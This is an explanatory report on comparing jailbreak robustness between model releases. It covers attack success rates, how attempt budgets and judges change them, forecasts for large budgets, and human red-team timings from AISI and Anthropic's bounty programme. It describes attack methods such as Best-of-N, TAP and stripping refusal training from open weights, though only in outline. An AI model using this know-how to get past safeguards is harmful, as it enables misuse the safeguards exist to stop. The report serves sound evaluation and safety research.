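# Comparing the jailbreak robustness of language model releases: attacker effort, access and success criteria

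## What a jailbreak test measures

Developers of large language models try to make them refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give such help anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term in its glossary as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also defines jailbreaking by the purpose of the prompts, so an input that fails still qualifies under both definitions. Counting successes requires a narrower definition, in which an attack is a jailbreak only if it works.

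A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs or outputs, or banning an account that keeps making prohibited requests. A release is a version of a model that a developer puts into use under its own name or version number. Developers commonly publish the results of tests they run before a release, and government institutes and independent testers publish figures too. Readers compare these figures to see whether the newest release is harder to jailbreak than the previous one or a competitor's.

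### An invented test of two releases

Suppose a developer deploys Release A in spring and Release B in autumn. A tester writes twenty harmful requests that both releases should refuse, then tries to get them answered. This is red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. In each attempt on Release A, the tester sends it a request modified with some attack, and it generates a response. A judge then decides whether the response really gives the forbidden help. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with written instructions.

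The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge records a successful attack. The judge records a success on six of the twenty requests for Release A and three for Release B, so their ASRs are 30% and 15%. The name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attack attempts. If the tester made two hundred attempts on Release A and succeeded on six of the twenty requests, the ASR would still be 30%.

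Release B's measured jailbreak rate is half of Release A's, but the two releases were tested under different conditions. In spring, specialists spent a week on Release A. They could try each request ten times, and they used a developer interface with no filter on the answers. In autumn, a program sent each request to Release B once, through the public website, where a filter screens every answer. The spring judge counted any response that began to comply, while the autumn judge counted only complete and accurate instructions. Each of these changes tends to lower Release B's rate, so Release B may be no better at refusing than Release A. The percentages don't rule out that both releases contain the same model.

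### The model, the system and the result

Because of that last possibility, it helps to distinguish the model from the target system. The target system is everything the attacker faces in a test: the model, its settings, and any filters, monitors and account rules around it. The settings include the developer's standing instructions to the model, the limit on answer length, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A developer can change any of these without changing the model.

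The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards are meant to prevent an attacker who has access to the model from eliciting harmful behaviour, access safeguards to prevent the attacker from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards to keep the other two working over time. A red team that tests through an account supplied by the developer bypasses the access safeguards, so its result doesn't show how well they work.

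Robustness is a property of the target system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in its glossary as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, which includes withstanding deliberate attempts to misuse the system. A jailbreak test result also depends on the attacker and the judge, so a change in either one can change the result even when the system stays the same.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the attack success rate can change when only the attack changes. The experiment used attacks that come in many variants, though testers usually report the rate for just one. Across two families of attack and three target models, the best single variant's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the rate for all variants combined, which counted a request as broken if any variant broke it. Testing only one variant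 would therefore have made the models look noticeably more robust than testing them all.

### From a score to a claim about robustness

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper by researchers at Microsoft, examines when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared. It draws on methods from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify concepts, such as democracy, that they cannot measure directly.

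"Release B scored 15% and Release A scored 30%" describes the results of two tests. "Release B complies less often than Release A with harmful requests of this kind" is an inference, because it extends the results from the twenty requests tested to all others like them. "Release B is safer" is an evaluation, and it needs a further argument that complying with such requests is a fair measure of safety. Readers of a results table tend to go straight from the description to the evaluation.

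For the inference to mean anything, there has to be some definite quantity that the ASR estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criteria.** These settle, for any response to any harmful request, whether it counts as a success. The authors call them an "oracle", because a tester generally cannot consult them directly. Where a company policy defines misuse, one can think of them as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks it.
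- **A distribution of harmful requests.** This fixes which requests are of interest and how much weight each kind carries.
- **Attack conditions.** These are the constraints, resources and information under which the attacker works. The attacker budget (attempts, working time, computation and money) goes here, and so do the attacker's skill and access.

With all three in place, the quantity of interest is the attack success probability: the chance that an attack under these conditions meets the success criteria on a request drawn from the distribution. For a test with one attempt per request, that quantity and its estimate are

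$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(L(\tau(P_i));P_i).$$

Here *P* is a harmful request, *τ* is whatever the attack does to it, *L* is the target system, and *s* and *J* return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ASR differs from *α* in using the tester's *n* requests instead of the whole distribution 𝒟, and the judge *J* instead of the success criteria *s*. In statistical terms, *α* is the estimand and the ASR is the estimate. If the attacker has several attempts, the definition also needs a rule for combining the responses to each request into one verdict, and a different rule gives a different *α*.

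A threat model can be precise without being sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that criterion without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Better measurement would not fix this, because the fault is in the definition.

### Coherence and validity

Two requirements follow, and Chouldechova and colleagues hold that a comparison which meets both is a meaningful one.

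They require the estimands to have conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. They illustrate this with a medical trial in which 40% of patients on standard care and 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years. If the trial was large and well run, those figures are evidence about which treatment keeps people alive. But suppose the researchers followed the patients on standard care for three years and those on the new treatment for only two. Everyone alive at three years was also alive at two, so the shorter follow-up makes the new treatment look better whether or not it works. Enrolling ten times as many patients would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this bias.

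A request that is jailbroken on the first attempt also counts as jailbroken within ten, so a system's measured resistance can only stay the same or fall as more attempts are allowed. In the hypothetical test, Release A was tested with more attempts per request than Release B, which could make it look less resistant even if the two were equally so.

The usual statistical checks do not catch this. With only twenty requests, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a third of pairs of tests with the same underlying success rate. If a tester uses two thousand requests and the judge records 600 successes against 300, chance is no longer a serious explanation, but the specialists, the ten attempts and the missing filter could still explain the gap.

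Coherence can also fail because of the requests used. Evaluators sometimes report that a system is more vulnerable in one area of harm than in another, say adult content against hate speech, because its ASR there is higher. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests across areas, so those in one area may be harder for the system to handle safely. They accept that if the requests in each area follow the pattern of what real users send, the two rates show where the system misbehaves more often in practice, but not where it is weaker in an absolute sense. The same caution applies to two releases tested on different lists of requests.

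Measurement validity requires each ASR to measure the quantity it stands for. One problem is that the requests on the list may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written for a 2024 comparison of jailbreak methods. Each request was supposed to violate the usage policies of major providers. The models of that time answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack, but the requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", the reviewers found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two; the other seven were borderline. I think the high rates in such categories reflect a loose idea of harm at least as much as they reflect the models.

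The judge can also make the comparison invalid. If it errs more often on one release's answers than on the other's, two equally robust releases can appear unequal.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same test on both releases is neither sufficient nor necessary for the results to be comparable. If a developer trains a new release on data that include the requests from a public test, that test no longer measures the same thing for the new release as it did for the old one. An evaluator who wants to know how much toxic speech a system produces in Canada, on the other hand, needs separate procedures for English and French. The two results can still be comparable if both procedures use the same definition of toxic speech.

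The framework has a weakness in the attack conditions. This part of the threat model must cover attempts, hours, skill and access, but the paper's worked cases concern automated attacks and the number of responses they draw. The definition does not solve the harder problem of specifying a human red team's skill precisely enough to match it in a second test.

### The argument, and a reply to it

With these terms the case against reading a ranking straight off published figures is short:

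1. A test result depends on how many attempts the attackers had, how long they worked, how skilled they were, what they could reach and what counted as success, as well as on the release.
2. These conditions usually change from one published test to the next.
3. So a difference between two results does not by itself show a difference in robustness.

Experiments have shown that a jailbreak test's success rate depends on the test conditions. For example, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. They ranked attacks rather than releases, but comparisons of releases use the same success rate.

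Establishing that conditions vary between tests requires looking at actual reports, and often a reader cannot check the conditions from those. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of the attack success rate (ASR) were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state which attackers they are considering and what they assume about them. It also notes that safeguards that were robust enough at launch may not remain so as new jailbreaks are developed. Two competent tests of the same unchanged system, run a year apart, can therefore correctly reach different results.

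The words "by itself" make the conclusion weaker than it may sound. *Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop paper that preceded the NeurIPS one, made the stronger claim that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later version examines when they can be compared, which seems to me the better question. The argument also doesn't apply to red teaming that aims only to find failures, because one working jailbreak proves that a jailbreak exists, whatever the conditions.

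A comparison can still be informative when test conditions differ, because the differences have a direction and a size. If Release B had faced the specialists and the ten attempts and still scored lower than Release A, the mismatch would have strengthened the case for Release B. Even when the mismatch favours the newer release, the gap may be too large for the mismatch to explain. If amateurs jailbreak one release within minutes and experts spend weeks failing to jailbreak another, a stricter judge or a few extra attempts are unlikely to account for the whole difference. To tell whether the gaps between real releases are this large, we need to measure how much each condition can change a result.

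## How many attempts the attacker gets

Attempts are the easiest test condition to count, and basic probability shows how much they can change a result. An attempt is one response that the target system generates for the attacker. ASR@K is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to K attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is therefore the success rate with one attempt per request, and ASR@100 is the rate with up to 100.

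### From one attempt to K

Take one harmful request, and let *p* be the chance that a single attempt on it succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, all K of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K. The attacker needs only one success, which comes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. Each of the *n* requests on a list has its own *p*, and averaging over the list gives the expected result of the test:

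$$\mathrm{ASR@}K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^K\Big].$$

If a request has a 1% chance of being answered on each independent attempt (*p* = 0.01), a tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal, but an attacker who tries it a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

The formula applies to each request before averaging, so two releases with similar average *p* can have very different ASRs at large K. Suppose every request in Release A has *p* = 0.02, while in Release B a fifth of the requests have *p* = 0.2 and the rest have *p* = 0.

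| Attempts per request | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 20% |

With one attempt, Release B looks twice as vulnerable as Release A. The curves cross between nine and ten attempts, and at a hundred Release A is far more vulnerable. Release B's success rate levels off at 20% because the other 80% of requests never succeed. A tester who put Release B's average *p* of 0.04 into the formula, as if every request were equally likely to succeed, would predict a 98% success rate at a hundred attempts.

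Both rankings are valid, because Release A is better against people who give up after one or two attempts and Release B is better against someone who has automated the attack. Reporting only one value of K implicitly assumes one of these attackers.

The formula also shows why a reader cannot always compare scores from tests that allowed different numbers of attempts. In the previous section's invented test, Release A scored 30% with ten attempts per request and Release B scored 15% with one. If all of Release A's requests were equally hard, its score with one attempt would be 3.5%. If instead six of the twenty requests always succeeded and the others never did, its score with one attempt would be 30%. Release B's 15% lies between these limits, so the two scores do not show which release is more robust to a single attempt, even leaving aside chance and every other mismatch between the tests.

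### Two safeguards around one model

Real target systems differ in how successful attacks are spread across requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put different safeguards around the same open-weight model, Gemma-2-9B, and made a hundred attempts on each of a hundred harmful requests. One safeguard has the model assess the request and answer it in a single response, while another uses a separate classifier to screen the request first. Against the same attack, the self-assessment stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%.

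On those figures, an attempt was about 22 times more likely to get past the classifier than the self-assessment. Yet over the hundred attempts at each request, the classifier failed on fewer requests because its failures were more concentrated. Of 10,000 attempts in total, roughly 440 got past the classifier, all on the same 10 requests, while roughly 20 got past the self-assessment, spread over 12.

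Zhang and colleagues attribute the scatter to the model generating a new self-assessment each time, which makes every attempt another chance for a wrong verdict. The classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, and this attack sent the same input every time. The self-assessment no longer has the large advantage it had on single attempts, but the difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two, especially as the self-assessment's count on this model moved from 15 to 8 when the researchers repeated an earlier run.

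### One method scored on 392 responses, another on one

Published comparisons sometimes mix values of K without warning. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method with an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model now useful mainly for illustrating this problem. The new method scored 0.89 and the older one 0.31.

For each request, the new method drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The old method refined its attack over 500 steps and then drew one response. The new method's figure is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the old method's is an ASR@1. With 392 attempts, even a request with *p* = 0.01 succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would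 have given the old method 392 attempts too, using the intermediate versions of its attack.

They then reran the new method on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses per request under every setting, to test whether the settings themselves made the models more vulnerable. The settings mostly had no such effect. The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

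ASR@K can rise while the average stays the same because *p* varies across requests. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so each request either always succeeds or never does, and extra attempts don't help. Raising the temperature lowered *p* for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. With 49 attempts, an attacker gains more from those small increases than they lose from the decreases.

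Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from the comparison by Chu and colleagues, without any attack, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the strongest of their 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The result shows that the attack may contribute little to a high ASR at 50 attempts, although the two groups used different judges. Many of the requests are barely harmful, so the 83% does not measure danger.

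### Eleven attacks under a shared budget

The obvious remedy is to give every attack the same number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 published attacks on five models, with up to 100 attempts per request. Its protocol counts every response the target system generates, including refusals, responses blocked by a filter, and responses generated while an attack warms up. Each response in a batch counts separately. Testing of a request stops at the first success, and the paper reports ASR@K as a curve from K = 1 upwards.

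The protocol uses attempts as the common unit because every attack must query the target, and a tester can count queries even when the developer keeps the model's workings private. Some attacks also use a second language model to write their inputs. The protocol logs those calls separately because computation and money are budgets distinct from attempts.

Which attack succeeded more often depended on the number of attempts allowed. TAP is an adaptive attack, meaning that it changes in response to the target system's replies, while Best-of-N sampling keeps submitting random variations of the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five attempts, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. At a hundred attempts, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

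The early gap is 34 of the 200 requests, but the late one is only nine, which chance could plausibly produce. He et al. resampled the requests 2,000 times and also warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. Averages over all five models on a second list of requests show the same reversal more clearly: TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% at five attempts and trailed by 71.6% to 78.6% at a hundred. Another attack, PAIR, ranked eighth at one attempt, third at five and sixth at a hundred. But one attack came first at every budget they list.

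These are rankings of attacks, but rankings of releases can change in the same way, because each pairing of an attack with a release has its own set of *p* values.

The figures in *Fair ASR* imply that which of two models is more robust depends on the attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed per request. With a hundred Best-of-N attempts, Llama-3.1-8B was jailbroken on 96.0% of requests and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on 93.0%, so the larger model looks slightly more robust. But the average number of attempts used per request, counting failures as a hundred, was 27.4 for the smaller model and 23.0 for the larger. That average equals the sum, over every budget from 0 to 99, of the share of requests not yet jailbroken. If the larger model had been at least as robust at every budget, its average would have been at least as high as the smaller model's. The larger model must therefore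 have been easier to jailbreak at some budget below a hundred. The second list of requests shows the same pattern, with the smaller model jailbroken on 95% of requests after a hundred attempts and the larger on 88%, and averages of 32.8 and 29.6 attempts respectively.

The choice of attack can change which model appears more robust, even when every attack gets the same number of attempts. At a hundred attempts, TAP succeeded on 22.5% of requests with gpt-oss-120b and 85.0% with GPT-4o, while Best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% and 54.5%. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks would rank the two models with confidence, unaware that the other attack reverses the order.

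### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

A hundred attempts may be too few to represent an attacker who can automate them, but running thousands for every request is expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to predict ASR@K at large K from tests with fewer attempts.

The starting point was Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, who made up to 10,000 attempts per request on the leading models of the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000. Across models the curves roughly followed a power law,

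$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}K)=a\,K^{-b},$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Plotted with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. From the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The errors had a pattern, though: for the models that ended with the highest rates, the forecasts were consistently too low. A comparison of forecasts would therefore have understated the difference between the weakest models and the rest.

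That power law was an observation without a theory. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar one from the spread of *p*. After many attempts the only requests left are those with very small *p*, so growth at large K depends on how many requests have a *p* close to zero. They assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and that attempts on a given request are independent. The share of requests still standing then shrinks in proportion to K^−α. If a tester has measured ASR@*n* with a small budget *n*, the forecast is

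$$\mathrm{ASR@}K\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 20% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 8% and gives a forecast of 92%. A larger α means that the remaining requests give way faster. (In one passage Feng and colleagues describe the effect of α the other way round, but their formulas are clear.)

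Their method, SABER, estimates α from the number of successes on each request. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, its forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its *p*, was off by 12.04 points.

The simpler method fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A request with *p* = 0.005 will show no success in 100 attempts about 61% of the time, but will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 99% of the time. A request with no successes is a censored result, which shows only that success takes more effort than the test spent.

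SABER's average makes its forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, because in five of the 12 combinations the true rate was above 98%, which leaves a forecast little room to be wrong. The largest error was about six points, so a gap of a few points between the forecasts for two releases would mean little. Feng and colleagues also stress that the fitted values are specific to the attack, model, judge and list of requests. An evaluator therefore has to estimate α anew for each release.

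In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the Beta assumption and argues that no fixed power law holds. In his model, the difficulty of a request, measured as −log *p*, roughly follows a bell curve. Very hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps growing as attempts accumulate. He tested this on two small Qwen models with 400 requests. He fitted his model to results from up to 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of requests that would still not have succeeded after 10,000. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model.

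However, for the forecast in the number of variations, he used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, which is more than the 10,000 he was predicting. The result is more useful as evidence about the shape of the curve than as a way to save effort. All the models he tested have nine billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unknown whether the curve looks the same for a large commercial system behind filters.

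Biroli also warns that in any forecast from a short list of requests, once the attacker has jailbroken nearly everything on the list, the rest of the curve reflects the single hardest request. With 400 requests, this happened on one model after only about a hundred attempts. Dropping the requests that never succeeded does not fix the problem, because it makes a release look weaker than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, it made the typical request appear about twice as easy to jailbreak. Biroli instead keeps these requests in the calculation as censored results.

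His model also generalizes the crossing example. Of two releases with the same typical difficulty, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty does worse at small budgets and better at large ones. He estimates a similar typical difficulty for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but a spread more than three times as large for Llama-3.1-8B. He adjusted the strength of the attack for each model to bring the typical success rate to a few percent, so the estimates don't rank the two fairly, but they suggest that large differences in spread also occur in real models.

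### When attempts are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that each attempt is an independent trial, but a test can break that assumption without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own work. One of their attacks sent the same text every time to a model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred responses therefore amounted to one attempt repeated a hundred times, and the resulting "ASR@100" was close to an ASR@1. They raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment.

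As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In their corrected runs, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio calls for a closer look but does not prove a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock message also produces identical responses.

Partial dependence is harder to spot. Suppose half of the possible wordings of an attack succeed on some request with probability 0.2 and the other half never succeed. An attacker who picks one wording and submits it ten times succeeds 45% of the time, while an attacker who uses a new wording for each attempt succeeds 65% of the time. Both tests would appear in a table as ten attempts, with the same average chance per attempt.

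With an adaptive attack such as TAP, *p* changes as the attack learns from earlier responses, so a single-attempt rate predicts later ones poorly. Account rules instead lower *p*. If the developer bans an account after twenty prohibited requests, the twenty-first attempt from it cannot succeed. The formula fits neither case, so the evaluator has to run the test at the budget of interest, with the account rules in force if they are part of the system under test.

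### When testing stops at the first success

Many testers save money by stopping work on a request as soon as one attempt succeeds. This doesn't distort the ASR@K curve, because ASR@K is the share of requests whose first success came at or before attempt K, for any K up to the limit of the test. But it causes problems when someone uses the same records to estimate *p*.

Suppose a request has a success probability of *p* = 0.02 on each attempt and the tester stops at the first success. A first success at attempt 25 gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 25, or 4%, while one at attempt 2 gives 50%. Early successes produce such high estimates that the average estimate is about 8%, four times the true value.

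Hughes and colleagues smoothed their curves by drawing attempts at random from records that end at the first success. For a request with a 2% chance of success on each attempt, that procedure would, on average, estimate a 42% chance of success within ten attempts, when the true figure is 18%. Inflated early points flatten a fitted line, which may be one reason some of their forecasts came out too low.

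With early stopping, a false positive from the judge also ends the testing of that request. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts has a 63% chance of passing at least one in a hundred such attempts. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the apparent successes by hand and reclassified the false ones as failures, but the program had already stopped attempting those requests. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 therefore level off at large K, as though further attempts would not have produced more successes.

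An evaluator who can afford it avoids these problems by making the same number of attempts, *M*, on every request and storing all the outcomes. If *k* of the *M* attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of K of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{K}\bigg/\binom{M}{K}.$$

With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, this gives 19% for K = 10. Averaging over the requests gives ASR@K for every K up to *M*, without assuming how *p* is spread. The attempts must still be genuinely different and must not build on one another, and the formula doesn't work for K above *M*. Under these conditions, a tester who has stored 100 attempts per request on one release can compare it with a release tested at ten attempts by computing ASR@10 for the first. Estimating ASR@100 from ten attempts would require a forecast, so a report that gives results at several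 attempt counts, as some developers' reports do, is more useful to later readers than one that gives a single rate.

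## The time and skill of human red teams

An automated attack can send a hundred variations of one request in minutes. A human attacker spends much of the time between attempts reading refusals and working out what to try next, so a count of attempts understates the work. Tests with human attackers often report hours instead. Time to jailbreak is the working time a red team needs to find a jailbreak that meets a stated criterion. The criterion is often that the jailbreak be universal, meaning that one reusable method works on most harmful requests in a category.

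### Working time, pooled hours and calendar time

Suppose five testers start testing a release on Monday morning, each working seven hours a day, and one finds a universal jailbreak on Wednesday evening. That tester has worked 21 hours, the team has worked 105, and three days have passed. A headline could accurately use any of these figures.

The fastest of the five testers took 21 hours to reach a first success. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, regardless of who does it or what came before, the fastest of five testers will on average need a fifth of the time that one tester would need alone. On that assumption, the pooled 105 hours are the better estimate of how long a single tester takes.

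The assumption often fails, because people build on what they have learned. If a certain attack takes anyone 30 hours to develop, a hundred testers who work 20 hours each will put in 2,000 hours without finding it, while one tester who spends 30 hours on it will succeed. Pooled hours are therefore hard to interpret without the number of people and the hours each worked. Calendar time is a poor measure of effort because it depends mostly on staffing, but it matters to a developer who has to fix a weakness before others find it.

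### The AI Security Institute's timings

Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) attack leading systems in partnership with the developers and record how long they take. The main comparison in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is between two unnamed systems released six months apart. The requests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but over 7 hours on the later one, where they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Once found, the two attacks performed similarly.

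The criterion was a high rate of compliance with requests the system was supposed to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, since a compliant answer can be inaccurate or useless to a novice.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the result a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That wording suggests successive models from one developer, but AISI mentions only two leading systems. AISI's own summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, limits the trend to "certain models and categories of harmful requests".

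AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Its experts needed very different amounts of time to jailbreak recent models from two providers in tests of biological misuse. They also jailbroke one model much faster for other kinds of harm than for biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, gives approximate times for comparisons of this kind: 30 minutes and 5 hours for two providers, and 10 minutes and 5 hours for two harm categories on the same model. Open-weight models took very little time, since an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusal training and switch off any filters. Even within one category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

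For the comparisons by provider, category and access, AISI states a stricter criterion than compliance. The jailbreak had to extract information about as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. These times may therefore not be comparable with the 10 minutes and the 7 hours.

In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, a model's capability was only weakly related to how often attacks on it succeeded, so readers can't assume that a more capable release will be harder to jailbreak. AISI measured capability by each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for about 10% of the variation in the models' average attack success rates (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

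Davies describes this as a slight positive trend, far smaller than the 40-fold change in time, and attributes most of the progress to developers' targeted investment in filters and training. The comparison is loose because success rates and hours are different units, but the low R² still shows that a capability score cannot replace a jailbreak test.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert red teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

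The difference between six and seven hours doesn't show that protection became weaker, because the two tests covered different harms and set different criteria. OpenAI also changed the safeguards after the six-hour test, so that result doesn't describe the system that customers received, and a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

### What a single timing can establish

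Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because of chance, since the same expert starting afresh on the same system might have the decisive idea in the second hour or the twelfth. A simple model can illustrate how much this matters, though AISI does not present its result this way.

Assume that the testers attacked each system once and that the chance of success per hour was constant for each system. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution. Let *T* be the observed time and *μ* the average over many repeated tests, with A for the earlier system and B for the later one. For two independent tests,

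$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{T_B/\mu_B}{T_A/\mu_A}\le x\right)=\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

This probability is 2.5% at *x* = 1/39 and 97.5% at *x* = 39, so the observed ratio will fall within a factor of 39 of the true ratio in 95% of cases. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 42/39, or about 1.1, to 42 × 39, or about 1,640. The later system may be barely more resistant than the earlier one, or over a thousand times more. If two systems were equally resistant, a gap of 42-fold or more in either direction would still occur in nearly 5% of such comparisons.

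Davies's approximate times give still less certain results under the same assumptions:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 42 | 1.1 to 1,640 |
| Harm category, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 0.8 to 1,170 |
| Provider | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 0.3 to 390 |

The last two intervals include 1, so on these timings alone an evaluator couldn't rule out that the two conditions were equally hard.

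Repeating the test narrows the interval considerably. If five independent runs on each system gave averages 42-fold apart, the interval would shrink to between 11 and 156. The evaluator must include the hours from any runs that end without success. Suppose four testers have eight hours each, and two succeed, after two and five hours, while the other two run out of time. Averaging only the successes gives 3.5 hours. Under the constant-chance model, the right estimate is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 23/2 = 11.5 hours.

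The model probably exaggerates the uncertainty in the 10-minute figure, since applying a published attack takes about the same time on any day. But differences in skill between testers would widen the interval. AISI presents the pair to illustrate significant progress in certain systems, so its ratio is likely to be larger than a typical one, and no interval corrects for that choice of example.

### Thousands of hours without success

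Hiring more attackers is one way to get more than a single run. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) recruited a crowd to test a safeguard made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The safeguard consists of classifiers, models trained to detect harmful content, which screen both users' messages to Claude and its replies. The crowd tested a prototype built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

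Anthropic selected 405 people from 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. They ranged from professors and experienced red teamers to newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Each had to find one method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

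None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gives, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six with all their reports combined.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs by counting the blocks of time in which each person used the system. They calibrated the count against participants' self-reported hours from surveys. The estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They paid $50 per survey response and almost $3,000 in all, so the calibration relies on fewer than 60 responses. They acknowledge that self-reports may have inflated the total, and their headline figure is a more cautious "over 3,000" hours.

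This result is censored, so it gives only a lower limit on the time to jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, no success in 4,720 hours would imply with 95% confidence that the average time is at least about 1,600 hours. Using the lower end of the estimated hours lowers that limit to about 1,100.

Neither limit shows how long one determined expert would take. The 4,720 hours average 26 per active participant, so the programme provides little evidence about attacks that need hundreds of hours from one person. Dividing 4,720 by AISI's seven hours would be a mistake for the same reason, and also because the systems and criteria differed.

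The result also depends on Anthropic's threshold for success. Nine reports passed on at least seven of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. If seven had been enough, the programme would have recorded about one success per 520 hours worked. However, Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicate.

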